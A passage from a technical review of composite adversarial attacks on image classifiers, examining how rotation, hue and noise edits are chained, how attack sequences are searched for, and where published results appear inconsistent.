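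With a bound of 8/255 on the change to any colour value, the first attack might raise a pixel's red value by the full 8/255. If the second attack then adds 5/255, re-projection cuts the total from 13/255 back to 8/255. If it subtracts 5/255 instead, the total is 3/255 and needs no correction. For a bound on the L₂ distance, re-projection shrinks the whole change by one factor, so a change of length 0.8 under a bound of 0.5 would be multiplied by 0.625.

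For the first kind of bound, the best sequence that Mao and colleagues found runs the same noise attack twice and then a different one, each with the full limit of 8/255. Without re-projection, the three changes could add up to 24/255.

Re-projection gives later steps more freedom than dividing the limit does, because the next attack can completely reverse one that pushed a pixel the wrong way. If a 10-degree limit is divided into two rotations of up to 5 degrees each, an attacker who first turns the picture by +5 degrees can only reach totals between 0 and +10 with the second, even if the harmful angle is −10.

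Yet re-projection in pixel space does not work for rotation, because it doesn't return a rotated picture. Noise is an amount added to each pixel, so it is still noise after clipping or shrinking. Shrinking the pixel change caused by a rotation, however, blends the rotated picture with the original. In the rotation test described below, the attacked pictures lay at an average L₂ distance of up to 65.5 from the originals. For ImageNet, Mao and colleagues used a bound of 3. Shrinking a distance of 65.5 to 3 would give a blend of about 95% original and 5% rotated picture, a fainter version of the double exposure in CSP's surrogate image. Hue has the same problem, because a clipped pixel change generally no longer corresponds to one shift of the colour wheel. Brightness is the exception, since clipping a uniform shift of 0.2 to 8/255 gives a weaker brightness edit.

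The numerical bound is a poor fit too, because natural-looking edits can be large in pixel norm, as Hsiung and colleagues note about their own edits. A bound that keeps noise faint would rule out nearly all such edits, and raising it enough to allow a 10-degree rotation would also allow very heavy noise.

Mao and colleagues accordingly set no such bound for their unrestricted attacks, which include fog and other image corruptions. They set the limit to 1 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, which allows any change. The best unrestricted sequence they found applies fog twice at full strength and then adds noise. VCSP would have required each use of fog to be weaker.

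An attacker could also re-project the parameter instead of the pixels. For rotation, the attack would track the total angle and clip it to between −10 and 10 degrees after each step, while letting every step use the full range. This would enforce the limit exactly and let a later rotation undo an earlier one. Sun and colleagues did not compare this approach with their division of the limits.

### The rotation-only experiment

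To investigate why VCSP works, Sun and colleagues attacked one hardened network with one, two or three rotations, dividing the 10-degree limit among them. They chose rotation because repeated rotations allow no larger total angle than a single one, so any gain from repetition must come from something other than a wider limit.

| Rotations | Limit on each | Gradient steps per rotation | Robust accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Time cost | Average L₂ distance |
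|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±10° | 2 | 61.3 | 8.3 | 48.4 | 58.7 |
| 1 | ±10° | 1 | 61.6 | 8.3 | 35.9 | 65.5 |
| 2 | ±5° | 1 | 61.0 | 8.7 | 35.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | ±3.3° | 1 | 60.3 | 9.7 | 37.4 | 49.0 |

With one gradient step per rotation, increasing the number of rotations from one to three raised the success rate from 8.3% to 9.7% and reduced the average L₂ distance by a quarter. Sun and colleagues take this as confirmation that longer sequences make attacks more effective and the images more natural.

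The gain in success is tiny and probably comes from three pictures. Sun and colleagues write that the network was a CIFAR-10 model, but two of the four average distances are too large for CIFAR-10. The largest possible L₂ distance between two CIFAR-10 images, from pure black to pure white, is √3072 ≈ 55.4 on the 0–1 scale. The distances do match those that the same paper reports for ImageNet.

The percentages also suggest a test set of 310 images. The four robust accuracies correspond to 190, 191, 189 and 187 images out of 310. Every accuracy in the paper's main ImageNet comparison also corresponds to a whole number of images out of 310, although Sun and colleagues say that test set has 500. If so, the success rates fit a network that initially classified 206 images correctly, of which the attacks fooled it on 17, 17, 18 and 20.

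Random starting values alone could produce the gain of 1.4 percentage points that Sun and colleagues report. They give no spread for their experiment, which seems to have used a very small set of images. In the ImageNet tests by Hsiung and colleagues, the success rate of a single rotation had a reported spread of 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the network.

The running times are also hard to interpret. Two rotations with one step each took 35.6, while one rotation with two steps took 48.4, although both need the same number of gradient steps. Adding the second one-step rotation apparently added no time. Some fixed overhead, such as loading the model, may have inflated the slower run.

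### Do repeated random starts explain the gain?

Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to random starting points. Each edit gets its own, so a sequence with three rotations has three starting points. They argue that this makes the search less likely to get stuck at a low local maximum of the loss.

The idea is plausible for rotation, since Engstrom and colleagues had much more success with random tries than with gradient steps. But a second rotation in a VCSP sequence differs from a true restart, which goes back to the original picture and draws from the whole range of −10 to 10 degrees. The second rotation starts where the first one ended and can move only half as far.

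Dividing the limit also makes large starting rotations rarer. A uniform draw between −10/n and 10/n degrees has a variance of (10/n)²/3. Adding n independent draws gives n times that variance, so the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{n\cdot\frac{(10/n)^2}{3}}=\frac{10}{\sqrt{3n}}\ \text{degrees}.$$

This is 5.8 degrees for one rotation, 4.1 for two and 3.3 for three. The chance that the total exceeds 8 degrees in either direction drops even faster, from 20% to 4% and then to about 1%, because several draws must all be large and in the same direction. More draws therefore do not widen the random search of the angles. In practice the attack also tunes each rotation before it starts the next, so these figures describe only the random part of the search. If a network fails mostly at large angles, the random draws become less useful as the sequence gets longer, and the attack has to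 rely more on gradient steps.

A longer sequence also gives the attack more gradient steps and more chances to succeed. In the pseudocode by Hsiung and colleagues, the attack checks the label at the random starting value, before the first gradient step. If Sun and colleagues kept this procedure, a round with one single-step rotation would test two images, the starting one and the final one. Two rotations would test three images, and three rotations would test four.

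The first row of the table allows a fairer comparison. One rotation with two gradient steps takes as many steps as two rotations with one each, and would also try three pictures. It succeeded 8.3% of the time, against 8.7% for the two rotations, a difference of probably one picture. The table has no such match for three rotations. To isolate the effect of random starts, Sun and colleagues would have had to restart a single 10-degree rotation two or three times from the original picture and compare that with the longer sequences.

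They offer a second explanation, using hue as the example. A second hue shift of up to π/2 acts on a picture whose hue has already changed, so the total can exceed π/2. This is true, but the total still can't exceed π, which a single undivided shift could also reach. Splitting a rotation likewise gives the attacker no new angles.

### Why the pictures moved closer to the originals

Smaller net rotations can explain most of the drop in L₂ distance. The attack failed on over 90% of the images the network had classified correctly, so the average mainly reflects where failed searches stop.

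The final angle depends on the step size, which Sun and colleagues don't state. In the formula that Hsiung and colleagues used, a single step is 1.25 times the full width of the range, so it overshoots from any starting point and clipping sets the angle to one of its limits. A failed attack with one rotation would then always end at −10 or +10 degrees. With two rotations the total would be −10, 0 or +10 degrees, and with three it would be ±10 or ±3.3 degrees. When the rotations go in different directions, they at least partly cancel, and the picture ends up closer to the original.

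This would also explain the difference between the two single-rotation rows. With two gradient steps, the step size is 12.5 degrees, so the search can cross the range and then turn back, and it sometimes stops at an intermediate angle. The average distance was lower with two steps (58.7) than with one (65.5). Better tuning of a single rotation can therefore achieve part of the reduction in distance without dividing the limit, and some of the apparent advantage of repetition comes from comparing it with a search that may always have jumped to the extremes.

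### Could resampling contribute?

Two rotations of 5 degrees give the same angle as one of 10, but the resulting pictures differ slightly. After a rotation, the new pixel positions fall between the old ones, so the software has to estimate their colours from neighbouring pixels. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which blurs the picture slightly. A second rotation repeats this averaging and adds more blur.

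In one dimension, the worst case is a shift by half a pixel. A single white pixel on a black line becomes two pixels at 0.5 brightness. Another half-pixel shift in the same direction turns them into three pixels at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Shifting the original by one whole pixel would have kept the white pixel intact.

Extra gradient steps do not add blur in this way. In the pseudocode by Hsiung and colleagues, every step applies the new angle to the unrotated input of that rotation, so the software resamples the image once per rotation regardless of the number of steps. Blur and missing corners can mislead a classifier even when the total angle is harmless, and they may have contributed to the slightly higher success rates of the longer sequences.

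The effect of blur is probably weak if the test used ImageNet pictures, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much less visible detail from a large image than from one of 32 by 32 pixels. An experimenter could measure it by adding up the angles the attack chose, rotating the original picture once by the total and checking the label again. If only the repeatedly rotated version fools the network, the attack succeeded because of resampling or lost corners. Sun and colleagues do not report such a check, so their experiment can't separate these effects from the benefit of repeated starts.

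## Searching for a good sequence when its length is unknown

If edits may repeat, an attacker has to choose how many to use, which ones, in what order and how strong to make each. Gradients can set the strengths, but the other choices are discrete. CSP's scheduling matrix avoids this problem for the order, but its rows and columns must each sum to 1, which is possible only if there are as many positions as edits. The matrix can therefore be used to reorder a given collection of edits, but not to choose how many to include.

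Researchers have therefore tested whole sequences. They apply a candidate to a set of images, count how many the classifier still gets right, and use the results to choose the next candidates. Each test requires attacking the whole set again, so a good search needs few tests.

### How many sequences there are

Five edits used once each give 120 orders. With repetition, each position can hold any of the five, so there are 5ⁿ sequences of length n. For the lengths of five to eight that Sun and colleagues allowed, the total is

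$$5^5+5^6+5^7+5^8=3{,}125+15{,}625+78{,}125+390{,}625=487{,}500.$$

Four out of five of these sequences have eight edits, so a uniform draw from the whole space usually gives a sequence of the maximum length.

This count leaves out the strengths of the edits, which Sun and colleagues tune by gradient for each image during the test. Their timings imply that testing one seven-edit sequence on 500 CIFAR-10 images with VGG19 takes about 2.3 seconds. At that rate, testing all 487,500 sequences would take about 13 days on their single graphics card, which is slow but possible for one small network. Larger images, longer sequences or more kinds of edit would soon make it impractical to test every sequence.

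*Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) counts each strength of an edit separately. It uses ten operations from an image-processing library, such as contrast, sharpness and the amount of red, most of them with 20 or 30 fixed levels. This gives 211 combinations of operation and level. Any of them can fill any position, so there are 211ᴺ sequences of length N, or about 9.4 million sequences of three edits and about 418 billion of five.

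Mao and colleagues had a similar problem with their chains of noise attacks. Each position holds one of seven operations (six attacks and one that does nothing), with eight possible noise bounds and eight possible step counts. Three positions therefore give (8 × 8 × 7)³ ≈ 90 million encodings, some of which describe the same chain. Because one operation does nothing, a fixed-length encoding can also represent shorter chains.

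### Random search and a genetic algorithm

Random search is the simplest method. Volpi and Murino drew a sequence at random, applied it to every image in the set and measured the classifier's accuracy. They repeated this K times and kept the sequence with the lowest accuracy. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, and its chance of success doesn't depend directly on the size of the space. If a fraction q of all sequences is good enough for the attacker, the chance of drawing at least one of them is

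$$1-(1-q)^K.$$

A random draw of 1,000 sequences has a 63% chance of including at least one of the best 0.1%, and a draw of 3,000 has a 95% chance. These chances are the same whether there are a million possible sequences or a trillion.

Their second method was a genetic algorithm, which builds new candidates from the better old ones. It starts with ten random sequences and repeats three operations:

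1. *Selection.* The algorithm draws two groups of five parents, with probability proportional to 1 divided by the accuracy. A sequence that leaves 20% accuracy is four times as likely to become a parent as one that leaves 80%.
2. *Crossover.* It pairs the parents, cuts both sequences at the same random point and swaps the tails. If the parents are (contrast, brightness, red) and (sharpness, colour, blue) and the cut comes after the first edit, the children are (contrast, colour, blue) and (sharpness, brightness, red).
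3. *Mutation.* It replaces each edit with a random one with probability 0.1, so about 27% of three-edit sequences undergo at least one replacement.

The ten children then replace all the parents, and the algorithm separately records the best sequence so far. The table compares the two searches, with accuracies in per cent. The numbers of tests for evolution follow from Volpi and Murino's settings, which include running it three or six times and keeping the best result.

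| Task | Edits | Clean accuracy | Random search: tests | Random search: accuracy | Evolution: tests | Evolution: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3 | 99.3 | 10,000 | 16.0 | 6,000 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.6 | 1,000 | 72.4 | 3,030 | 56.5 |
| Street scenes (label for each pixel) | 5 | 86.2 | 500 | 45.8 | 1,530 | 31.1 |
| Face detection | 3 | 87.8 | 15,000 | 78.9 | 6,060 | 70.5 |
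| Face detection | 5 | 87.8 | 15,000 | 51.6 | 6,060 | 17.4 |

On digits and faces, evolutionary search found more harmful sequences than random search with fewer tests, so it was the better method. On CIFAR-10 and street scenes it had three times as many tests as random search, and some of its lead may come from the extra tests. The CIFAR-10 figure also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 15 points across three networks.

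Evolutionary search beat random search by the most on faces with five edits, where very harmful sequences seem to exist but random draws rarely find them. On the digits, evolutionary search needed about 310 tests on average to pass the level that only one random sequence in a thousand reaches.

### NSGA-II and searches with two goals

An attacker who wants only errors can keep the sequence with the lowest robust accuracy. One who also wants subtle changes or a fast attack has two goals, and usually no sequence is best on both. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002, looks for a whole set of good compromises. Take five sequences, with lower numbers better in both columns:

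| Sequence | Robust accuracy (%) | Average L₂ distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 |
| B | 24 | 14 |
| C | 26 | 13 |
| D | 40 | 12 |
| E | 30 | 15 |

One sequence dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. B dominates E because B leaves fewer images correctly classified and changes them less. Nothing dominates A, B, C or D, so these four form the first Pareto front. NSGA-II removes them, finds the front of what remains (here only E), and repeats this until every sequence has a rank.

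The next generation takes whole fronts in order of rank until one no longer fits. NSGA-II then prefers sequences in sparse parts of that front, so that the survivors cover the full range of compromises. It measures sparseness by the crowding distance: for each goal, the gap between a sequence's two neighbours on the front, divided by the range of the front, and then added up over the goals. For B and C this gives

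$$d_B=\frac{26-20}{20}+\frac{16-13}{4}=1.05,\qquad d_C=\frac{40-24}{20}+\frac{14-12}{4}=1.30.$$

The two ends, A and D, count as infinitely isolated. If only three places are free, A, D and C survive and B is dropped, although nothing dominates it. Crossover and mutation produce children as before, but here the parents compete with them for places.

Mao and colleagues used NSGA-II to find chains that lower robust accuracy with few gradient steps. They started with 20 random chains and added 10 new ones in each of 40 generations, for a total of 420. They scored each chain with a single sum of errors and steps, although NSGA-II can optimise the two separately. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) warn in *TESTNAV* that such a sum fixes the trade-off in advance and steers the search towards one part of the Pareto front.

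NSGA-II was compared with three other searches on a hardened CIFAR-10 network. One was Bayesian optimisation, which fits a quick-to-run statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the most promising chain to test next. Another used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network that proposes chains, based on how well its earlier chains did.

| Search | Robust accuracy (%) | Search time |
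|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 chains | 52.09 | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44 | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02 | 5 GPU-days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18 | 3 GPU-days |

NSGA-II did best, but random search had fewer than a quarter as many tests. A hundred random draws have a 63% chance of including one of the best 1% of chains, and 420 draws have a 99% chance. The comparison with the other two methods is more informative, since both ran for longer and still did worse. However, each figure seems to come from a single run, and Mao and colleagues don't report how much the results vary.

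The best single attack in their pool left 50.12% accuracy on what appears to be the same network. Random search and reinforcement learning therefore produced chains weaker than one well-chosen attack, probably because many chains in this space include attacks with tiny noise bounds or very few steps. Setting every attack to its full bound by hand would have avoided this.

### Nested evolution

Volpi and Murino treat the same edit at two strengths as two different edits, so changing a contrast factor from 1.2 to 1.3 is as big a move for their algorithm as replacing contrast with sharpness. Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, instead use an outer genetic algorithm to choose the filters and their order, and an inner search to tune the parameters of each sequence. This makes the outer search less likely to discard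 a good sequence because its first settings were poor.

The attack used five filters modelled on Instagram's, each with two parameters: the intensity of the effect and how much of the original picture to blend back in. NSGA-II selected for a high success rate and a low rate of detection by Feature Squeezing, a defence that simplifies a picture and flags it if the network's output changes too much.

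They tried three methods for the inner search. The first was another genetic algorithm. The second was an evolution strategy, which tests small random variations of the parameters and moves in the direction that improves results. The third makes one random change and keeps the better of the two versions. On unseen CIFAR-10 images, the first two changed the network's label on about 64% of images and the third on 56%. Feature Squeezing detected fewer than 5% of the successful images with each method.

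No filter could repeat in these experiments, and the best sequences used all five, so the outer search had only 120 orders to choose from, while the inner search had ten continuous parameters to set. The gap between 64% and 56% suggests that much of the attack's strength came from tuning the parameters.

### MES-VCSP and its neighbourhood search

Sun and colleagues also combine two searches, but both work on the sequence. NSGA-II first searches widely for sequences that give low robust accuracy and low L₂ distance, and a neighbourhood search then improves one promising sequence through small changes.

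The search starts with 20 random sequences of up to eight edits. In each of 20 rounds, crossover and mutation produce 20 more, and NSGA-II keeps the best 20 of the 40. The algorithm then picks one sequence at random from the first front and replaces it with an improved version found by the neighbourhood search.

A neighbour of a sequence differs from it in exactly one position. For CIFAR-10, the search eventually selected the sequence rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation, brightness. Replacing its first edit with hue, saturation, brightness or contrast gives four neighbours. The other six positions also have four alternatives each, so one sweep over the sequence tests 7 × 4 = 28 candidates.

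The search scores each of them by

$$\text{robust accuracy}+\lambda\,L_2,$$

with λ = 1, and lower scores are better. At each position it adopts the best replacement if that improves the score, and then moves on to the next position. If a sweep brings any improvement, it starts another. Otherwise it stores the sequence, appends a random edit and sweeps again, now with 8 × 4 = 32 candidates. In the main experiments it could add only one edit per call. At the end it returns the best sequence it has stored.

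A call that starts from length seven takes at least 28 + 32 = 60 tests. One that starts from length eight, which can't be extended, takes at least 32. Over 20 rounds, the calls therefore take at least 640 tests, more than the 420 that NSGA-II uses for its own candidates. The two sets of tests together cover at most a few tenths of a per cent of the space unless the sweeps repeat many times.

The published pseudocode accepts a move only if the worst neighbour beats the current sequence, which would almost never happen. This must be a mistake. The text describes the sensible rule, which compares the best neighbour with the current sequence.

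Replacing one edit can change the limits on others, because VCSP divides the limit on each type of edit among its uses. If brightness replaces the first rotation in the example, the remaining rotation may turn the picture by 10 degrees instead of 5, and the existing brightness edit may shift it by only 0.1 instead of 0.2, so three of the seven edits change.

Swapping two edits, by contrast, takes two replacements. To swap the first rotation with the brightness edit at the end, the search must pass through a sequence with one too many of one edit and one too few of the other, and it gets stuck if that sequence scores worse. If the search also tried swaps, it would have 19 more neighbours of the original sequence to test, and it could change the order without affecting the limits.

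The scale of the score is also a problem, because Sun and colleagues don't state whether robust accuracy enters the sum as a percentage or a fraction. If accuracy is a percentage, one point of it counts as much as one unit of distance, whereas if it is a fraction, fooling every image would be worth only one unit, and the neighbourhood search would mostly look for small changes. They found that a larger λ shifts the results towards small distances.

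Last, Sun and colleagues manually chose a sequence from the final front with reasonably good values on both goals, so another person might have chosen a different one.

### One sequence credited to two searches

To show that the neighbourhood search helps, Sun and colleagues compared it with random search for both CSP and VCSP. They used an ImageNet network hardened by fast adversarial training, a form of training on attacked images that needs relatively little compute. The numbers 0 to 4 stand for hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast.

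| Search | Sequence | Robust accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, CSP | [2,0,1,3,4] | 50.8 | 25.8 |
| Neighbourhood, CSP | [3,4,2,0,1] | 46.5 | 32.1 |
| Random, VCSP | [3,4,2,0,1,3,2,1] | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Neighbourhood, VCSP | [0,1,2,3,4,2,3,1] | 30.8 | 55.0 |

The sequence in the third row also appears in the paper's main ImageNet experiment, where Sun and colleagues present it as the result of the full MES-VCSP search on VGG19. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because a random search that drew 1,000 sequences uniformly would have about one chance in 490 of trying this one. The sequence also begins with the same five edits as the second row, in the same order, as if someone had extended that result by three edits.

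The experiment does not show that MES-VCSP beats random search, whether or not the table is labeled correctly. If the table is right, random search found the same sequence as the full search, so the main ImageNet result is no evidence that the evolutionary part of the search is needed. If the third row is mislabeled and holds the MES-VCSP sequence, the table has no random baseline for variable-length sequences, and it compares a sequence searched on VGG19 with one that was presumably searched on the hardened network itself.

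Both long sequences use saturation, rotation and brightness twice and hue and contrast once, so every edit has the same limit in both. Only the order differs, but the success rate is 43.6% for one and 55.0% for the other. These eight edits have 5,040 distinct arrangements, and a search restricted to them might achieve much of what the full search does.

The comparison for CSP is doubtful for a different reason. There are only 120 orders to test, far fewer than the thousand or so tests that MES-VCSP uses. A random search without repeats could have tried them all, so its poor result means that it drew few orders or had bad luck. Sun and colleagues don't state how many sequences any of the four searches tested. They also don't explain how the neighbourhood search worked for CSP, where replacing a single edit always produces a forbidden repeat. The table has no row for NSGA-II alone, so the contribution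 of each half of MES-VCSP is unknown.

### Picking a winner on a small set of images

A search measures each candidate on a sample of images, and the result contains luck. If a sequence truly leaves a share p of images correctly classified, its measured robust accuracy on n images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For p = 30%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points on 100 images, 2.0 on 500 and 0.5 on 10,000. Sun and colleagues searched with 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet.

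Choosing the best of many candidate sequences favours the lucky ones. Suppose 400 sequences would each reduce the classifier's true accuracy to 30%, and their measurement errors are independent. The lowest measured accuracy will then typically be about three standard errors too low, at roughly 16% on 100 images or 24% on 500. In practice the bias is smaller, because all candidates are tested on the same images, and images that are easy to attack with one sequence are easy with most others.

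A second test on fresh images removes this bias from the reported figure. Baia and colleagues did this openly. They searched on 200 CIFAR-10 images and tested on the other 9,800:

| Inner search | Success on the 200 search images (%) | Success on 9,800 unseen images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 70.0 | 63.7 |
| Genetic algorithm | 68.5 | 63.8 |
| Random change | 61.0 | 56.3 |

All three attacks lost 5 to 6 points, and the evolution strategy's small lead disappeared. Some of the drop may have occurred because the 200 search images were easier to attack than the rest.

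Mao and colleagues likewise searched on 4,000 training images and tested on the 10,000 test images. Sun and colleagues call their search images a training set, so their final figures presumably come from different images. Volpi and Murino reported the lowest accuracy their search found, measured on the same images they had searched with. For CIFAR-10 they used the whole test set, and this kind of luck can't explain a drop from 94.6% to 56.5%. Their street-scene figure comes from only 30 images.

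If a search picks the wrong sequence, testing that sequence on fresh images won't correct the choice. Suppose one sequence truly cuts a classifier's accuracy to 30% and another cuts it to 34%. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the weaker sequence will look better about one time in four on 100 images and one time in eleven on 500.

The problem was worse for ImageNet. VGG19 classified only 58.4% of the clean images correctly, so only about 58 of the 100 search images were useful for comparing sequences. On the test set, CSP's default order left 6.8% of images correctly classified and the selected sequence left 1.6%, or about seven and two images in a set of 100. Many sequences must have tied or differed by a single image, so the selection depended on L₂ distance. This may be why the selected sequence fell so far short of the best order of its own eight edits on the hardened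 network. Searching against a network that is harder to fool would have made strong sequences easier to distinguish.

### One sequence for all images or one for each

Baia and colleagues distinguish universal attacks, which apply the same change to every image, from per-image attacks, which run a new search each time. In a chain of edits, some choices can be universal and others not. Volpi and Murino fix everything in advance, including the strengths, as do Baia and colleagues. Mao and colleagues use the same sequence for all images but use gradients to fit the noise or the strengths to each one, as do Sun and colleagues. CSP's scheduling also adapts the order during the attack.

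An attacker who can choose a sequence for each image does at least as well as one who must use a single sequence throughout. Write c(i, s) = 1 if the classifier still gets image i right under sequence s, and 0 otherwise. For N images,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_s c(i,s)\;\le\;\min_s\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c(i,s).$$

Robust accuracy can be lower when an attacker picks the best sequence for each image than when the attacker uses the best universal sequence, which is the same for every image. Suppose a classifier gets four images right, sequence A fools it on the first and second, and sequence B fools it on the second and third. Either sequence alone leaves robust accuracy at 50%, but choosing between them for each image lowers it to 25%. A robustness score based on a universal sequence can therefore overstate how well the classifier resists an attacker who has time to work on each image.

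A per-image search also avoids the problem of small samples, because the attacker can see whether the label is wrong. But it must query the classifier again for every new picture, while a universal sequence with fixed strengths needs no further queries. Universal sequences also tend to carry over to other networks. When Mao and colleagues repeated their search for each defended CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was on average only 0.1 points lower than when they reused the chain found on one of them. The two orders that Sun and colleagues tested on the hardened network suggest that sequences of semantic edits may not carry over reliably.

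### Searches from 2025 and 2026

No work from these two years appears to extend VCSP directly by searching over order, repetition and length together. Newer methods mostly search separately for each image, and several use a language model to choose the edits.

The closest in spirit is the Adversarial Scenario Attack of Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*. It replaces edits such as rotation with written instructions for an image generator, for example to change the weather. A language model that can read images looks at the picture and proposes three instructions, one each for the background, the weather and the surface material or colour. The generator carries them out separately, and the attack scores each result by

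$$J=\max_{c\neq y}F_c-F_y,$$

where F_y is the classifier's confidence in the true label and F_c its confidence in another label c. The label is wrong when J is above zero.

If no instruction succeeds alone, a greedy search combines them. It starts with the highest-scoring one, adds the next best, and keeps the addition only if J rises. A new weather instruction replaces the old one, so a combination never has more than three parts. The language model then receives the winning and losing proposals and suggests new ones. Each round takes five to eight classifier queries, so the budget of 100 queries per image allows between about 13 and 17 rounds. An image counts as a success only if the language model also finds its main object still recognisable.

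Song and colleagues tested the attack on eight ImageNet classifiers, including transformers and two hardened networks. It succeeded more often than four earlier query-based attacks on all eight classifiers and needed the fewest queries on seven. The comparison is not quite fair, because most earlier attacks of this kind must keep their changes within a pixel norm, while a new background can change almost every pixel.

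The generator receives the combined instructions joined by "and" and applies them to the original picture in one pass. No edit works on the output of another, so the instructions aren't a sequence in the sense of CSP. The attack still offers a compromise between universal and per-image search, because instructions found for one image often worked on other images of the same class.

Attacks on single images now also use reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the distortions and trains an agent to apply them. At each step, the agent adds distortion to a sensitive region and removes some from a region where distortion has had little effect. MES-VCSP's neighbourhood search can only keep or increase the length of a sequence, so it has no comparable way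 to drop an edit that has become useless.

*ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) criticises automated attacks for relying on fixed sequences. In its system, language models tune three attack methods that run in parallel, and a mixing step blends the results for each image. Its successor, *ARMOR++* (2026), uses more attack methods and targets detectors of faked images. Both systems blend attacks instead of chaining them, so neither has to choose an order.

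Arif and colleagues stay closest to the older evolutionary work, and they can check their search against exhaustive results. They combine four image corruptions (speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation) in a fixed order, each at one of six levels, with level 0 meaning no change. That gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, and they tested every one on 10,000 images with a transformer classifier. They did the same for one text task and two programming tasks. The number of active corruptions can vary from zero to four, but no corruption can be used twice. The true Pareto fronts, which show the trade-off between damage to performance and similarity to the originals, contain combinations of one to four corruptions.

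NSGA-II recovered these fronts up to 2.15 times as fast as other searches, but it still had to test between 36% and 89% of all combinations, or roughly 460 to 1,160. Recovering a complete front is hard, since random sampling without repeats has to test 91% of the combinations on average to find every member of a ten-member front. Arif and colleagues chose NSGA-II's settings from 64 options by running them on the same four tasks, so its lead may be smaller on a new task.

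## How the number of edits changes attack success

Adding edits to a sequence nearly always raises attack success, but the gain ranges from less than one percentage point to more than fifty. Much of this difference depends on whether the total permitted change grows with the sequence. Each kind of edit has its own limit, so adding a new kind lets the attacker change the picture further. The total does not grow when the attacker repeats an edit under a limit divided among the repetitions, or adds another noise attack under the same overall bound.

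Some of the increase comes from how the attacks are designed. CSP stops at the first wrong label, so an image misclassified after two edits counts as a success no matter how many more edits the chain allows. Mao and colleagues keep every intermediate image and count the attack as successful if any of them fools the classifier. With the same order and settings, adding edits to a chain therefore can't lower its success rate, and the experiments mainly show how much the added edits raise it.

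### Adding new kinds of edit

Hsiung and colleagues added edits one at a time to ImageNet images and measured the robust accuracy of four ResNet-50 networks. The table shows this accuracy, as a percentage, for three of them: a standard network, one trained to resist pixel noise through fast adversarial training, and one trained on the composed attacks through GAT.

| Sequence | Standard | Fast adversarial training | GAT |
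|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.1 | 53.8 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 27.8 | 51.0 |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8 | 23.9 | 48.2 |
| Hue, saturation, rotation | 33.4 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| The same and brightness | 25.8 | 7.0 | 42.2 |
| The same and contrast | 21.1 | 3.6 | 38.9 |
| The same and pixel noise | 0.0 | 1.0 | 11.8 |

The fourth network was trained against noise with the usual, slower method. Its accuracy fell from 62.4% on clean images to 38.1% under a hue edit, 33.9% under two edits, 14.4% under four, 9.0% under five, and 2.8% when noise was added.

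Noise alone reduces the standard network's accuracy to zero, so its drop from 21.1% to zero in the last row is not due to the longer chain. The last row is more informative for the hardened networks. The GAT network kept 25.2% accuracy under noise alone and 38.9% under the five edits, but only 11.8% under all six together.

Hue accounts for almost half of the damage that the five edits do to the standard network. Each later edit accounts for less, but did more harm in the sequence than it does alone. In the next table, "alone" is an edit's success rate on clean images, and "added" is the percentage of the remaining correct answers that the network lost when the edit was added to the sequence.

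| Edit | Standard: alone | Standard: added | Fast adversarial training: alone | Fast adversarial training: added | GAT: alone | GAT: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 4.9 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 14.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Rotation | 12.2 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 46.9 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Brightness | 9.5 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 44.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Contrast | 5.9 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 48.6 | 3.3 | 7.8 |

On the standard network, contrast fooled the classifier on about one clean image in seventeen, but removed nearly one in five of the correct answers left after four edits. One would expect the opposite, since the images that survive several edits should be the hardest to attack. The differences for GAT are small compared with the spread between runs, which was 2 to 3 percentage points for some of its results.

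Adding an edit gives the search more orders to try as well as a new parameter. Two edits have 2 possible orders, three have 6 and five have 120. The figures for five edits match those of the scheduled attack, which can rearrange the sequence after a failed round.

### Combinations against the best single edit

A sequence of five edits might succeed only because it has five chances to do so. An ensemble that tries each edit on its own would have the same five chances, and its success rate can't exceed the sum of the five individual rates. The table compares this upper limit with the measured success rates, all in per cent. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

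| Data and network | Sum of the five single edits | Five edits, random order | Five edits, scheduled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, standard | 28.7 | 37.4 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, noise-trained | 51.3 | 63.8 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, GAT | 15.3 | 15.2 | 19.8 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34, standard | 14.5 | 17.8 | 28.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard | 66.8 | 59.1 | 72.9 |
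| ImageNet, ResNet-50, noise-trained | 91.9 | 77.6 | 85.6 |

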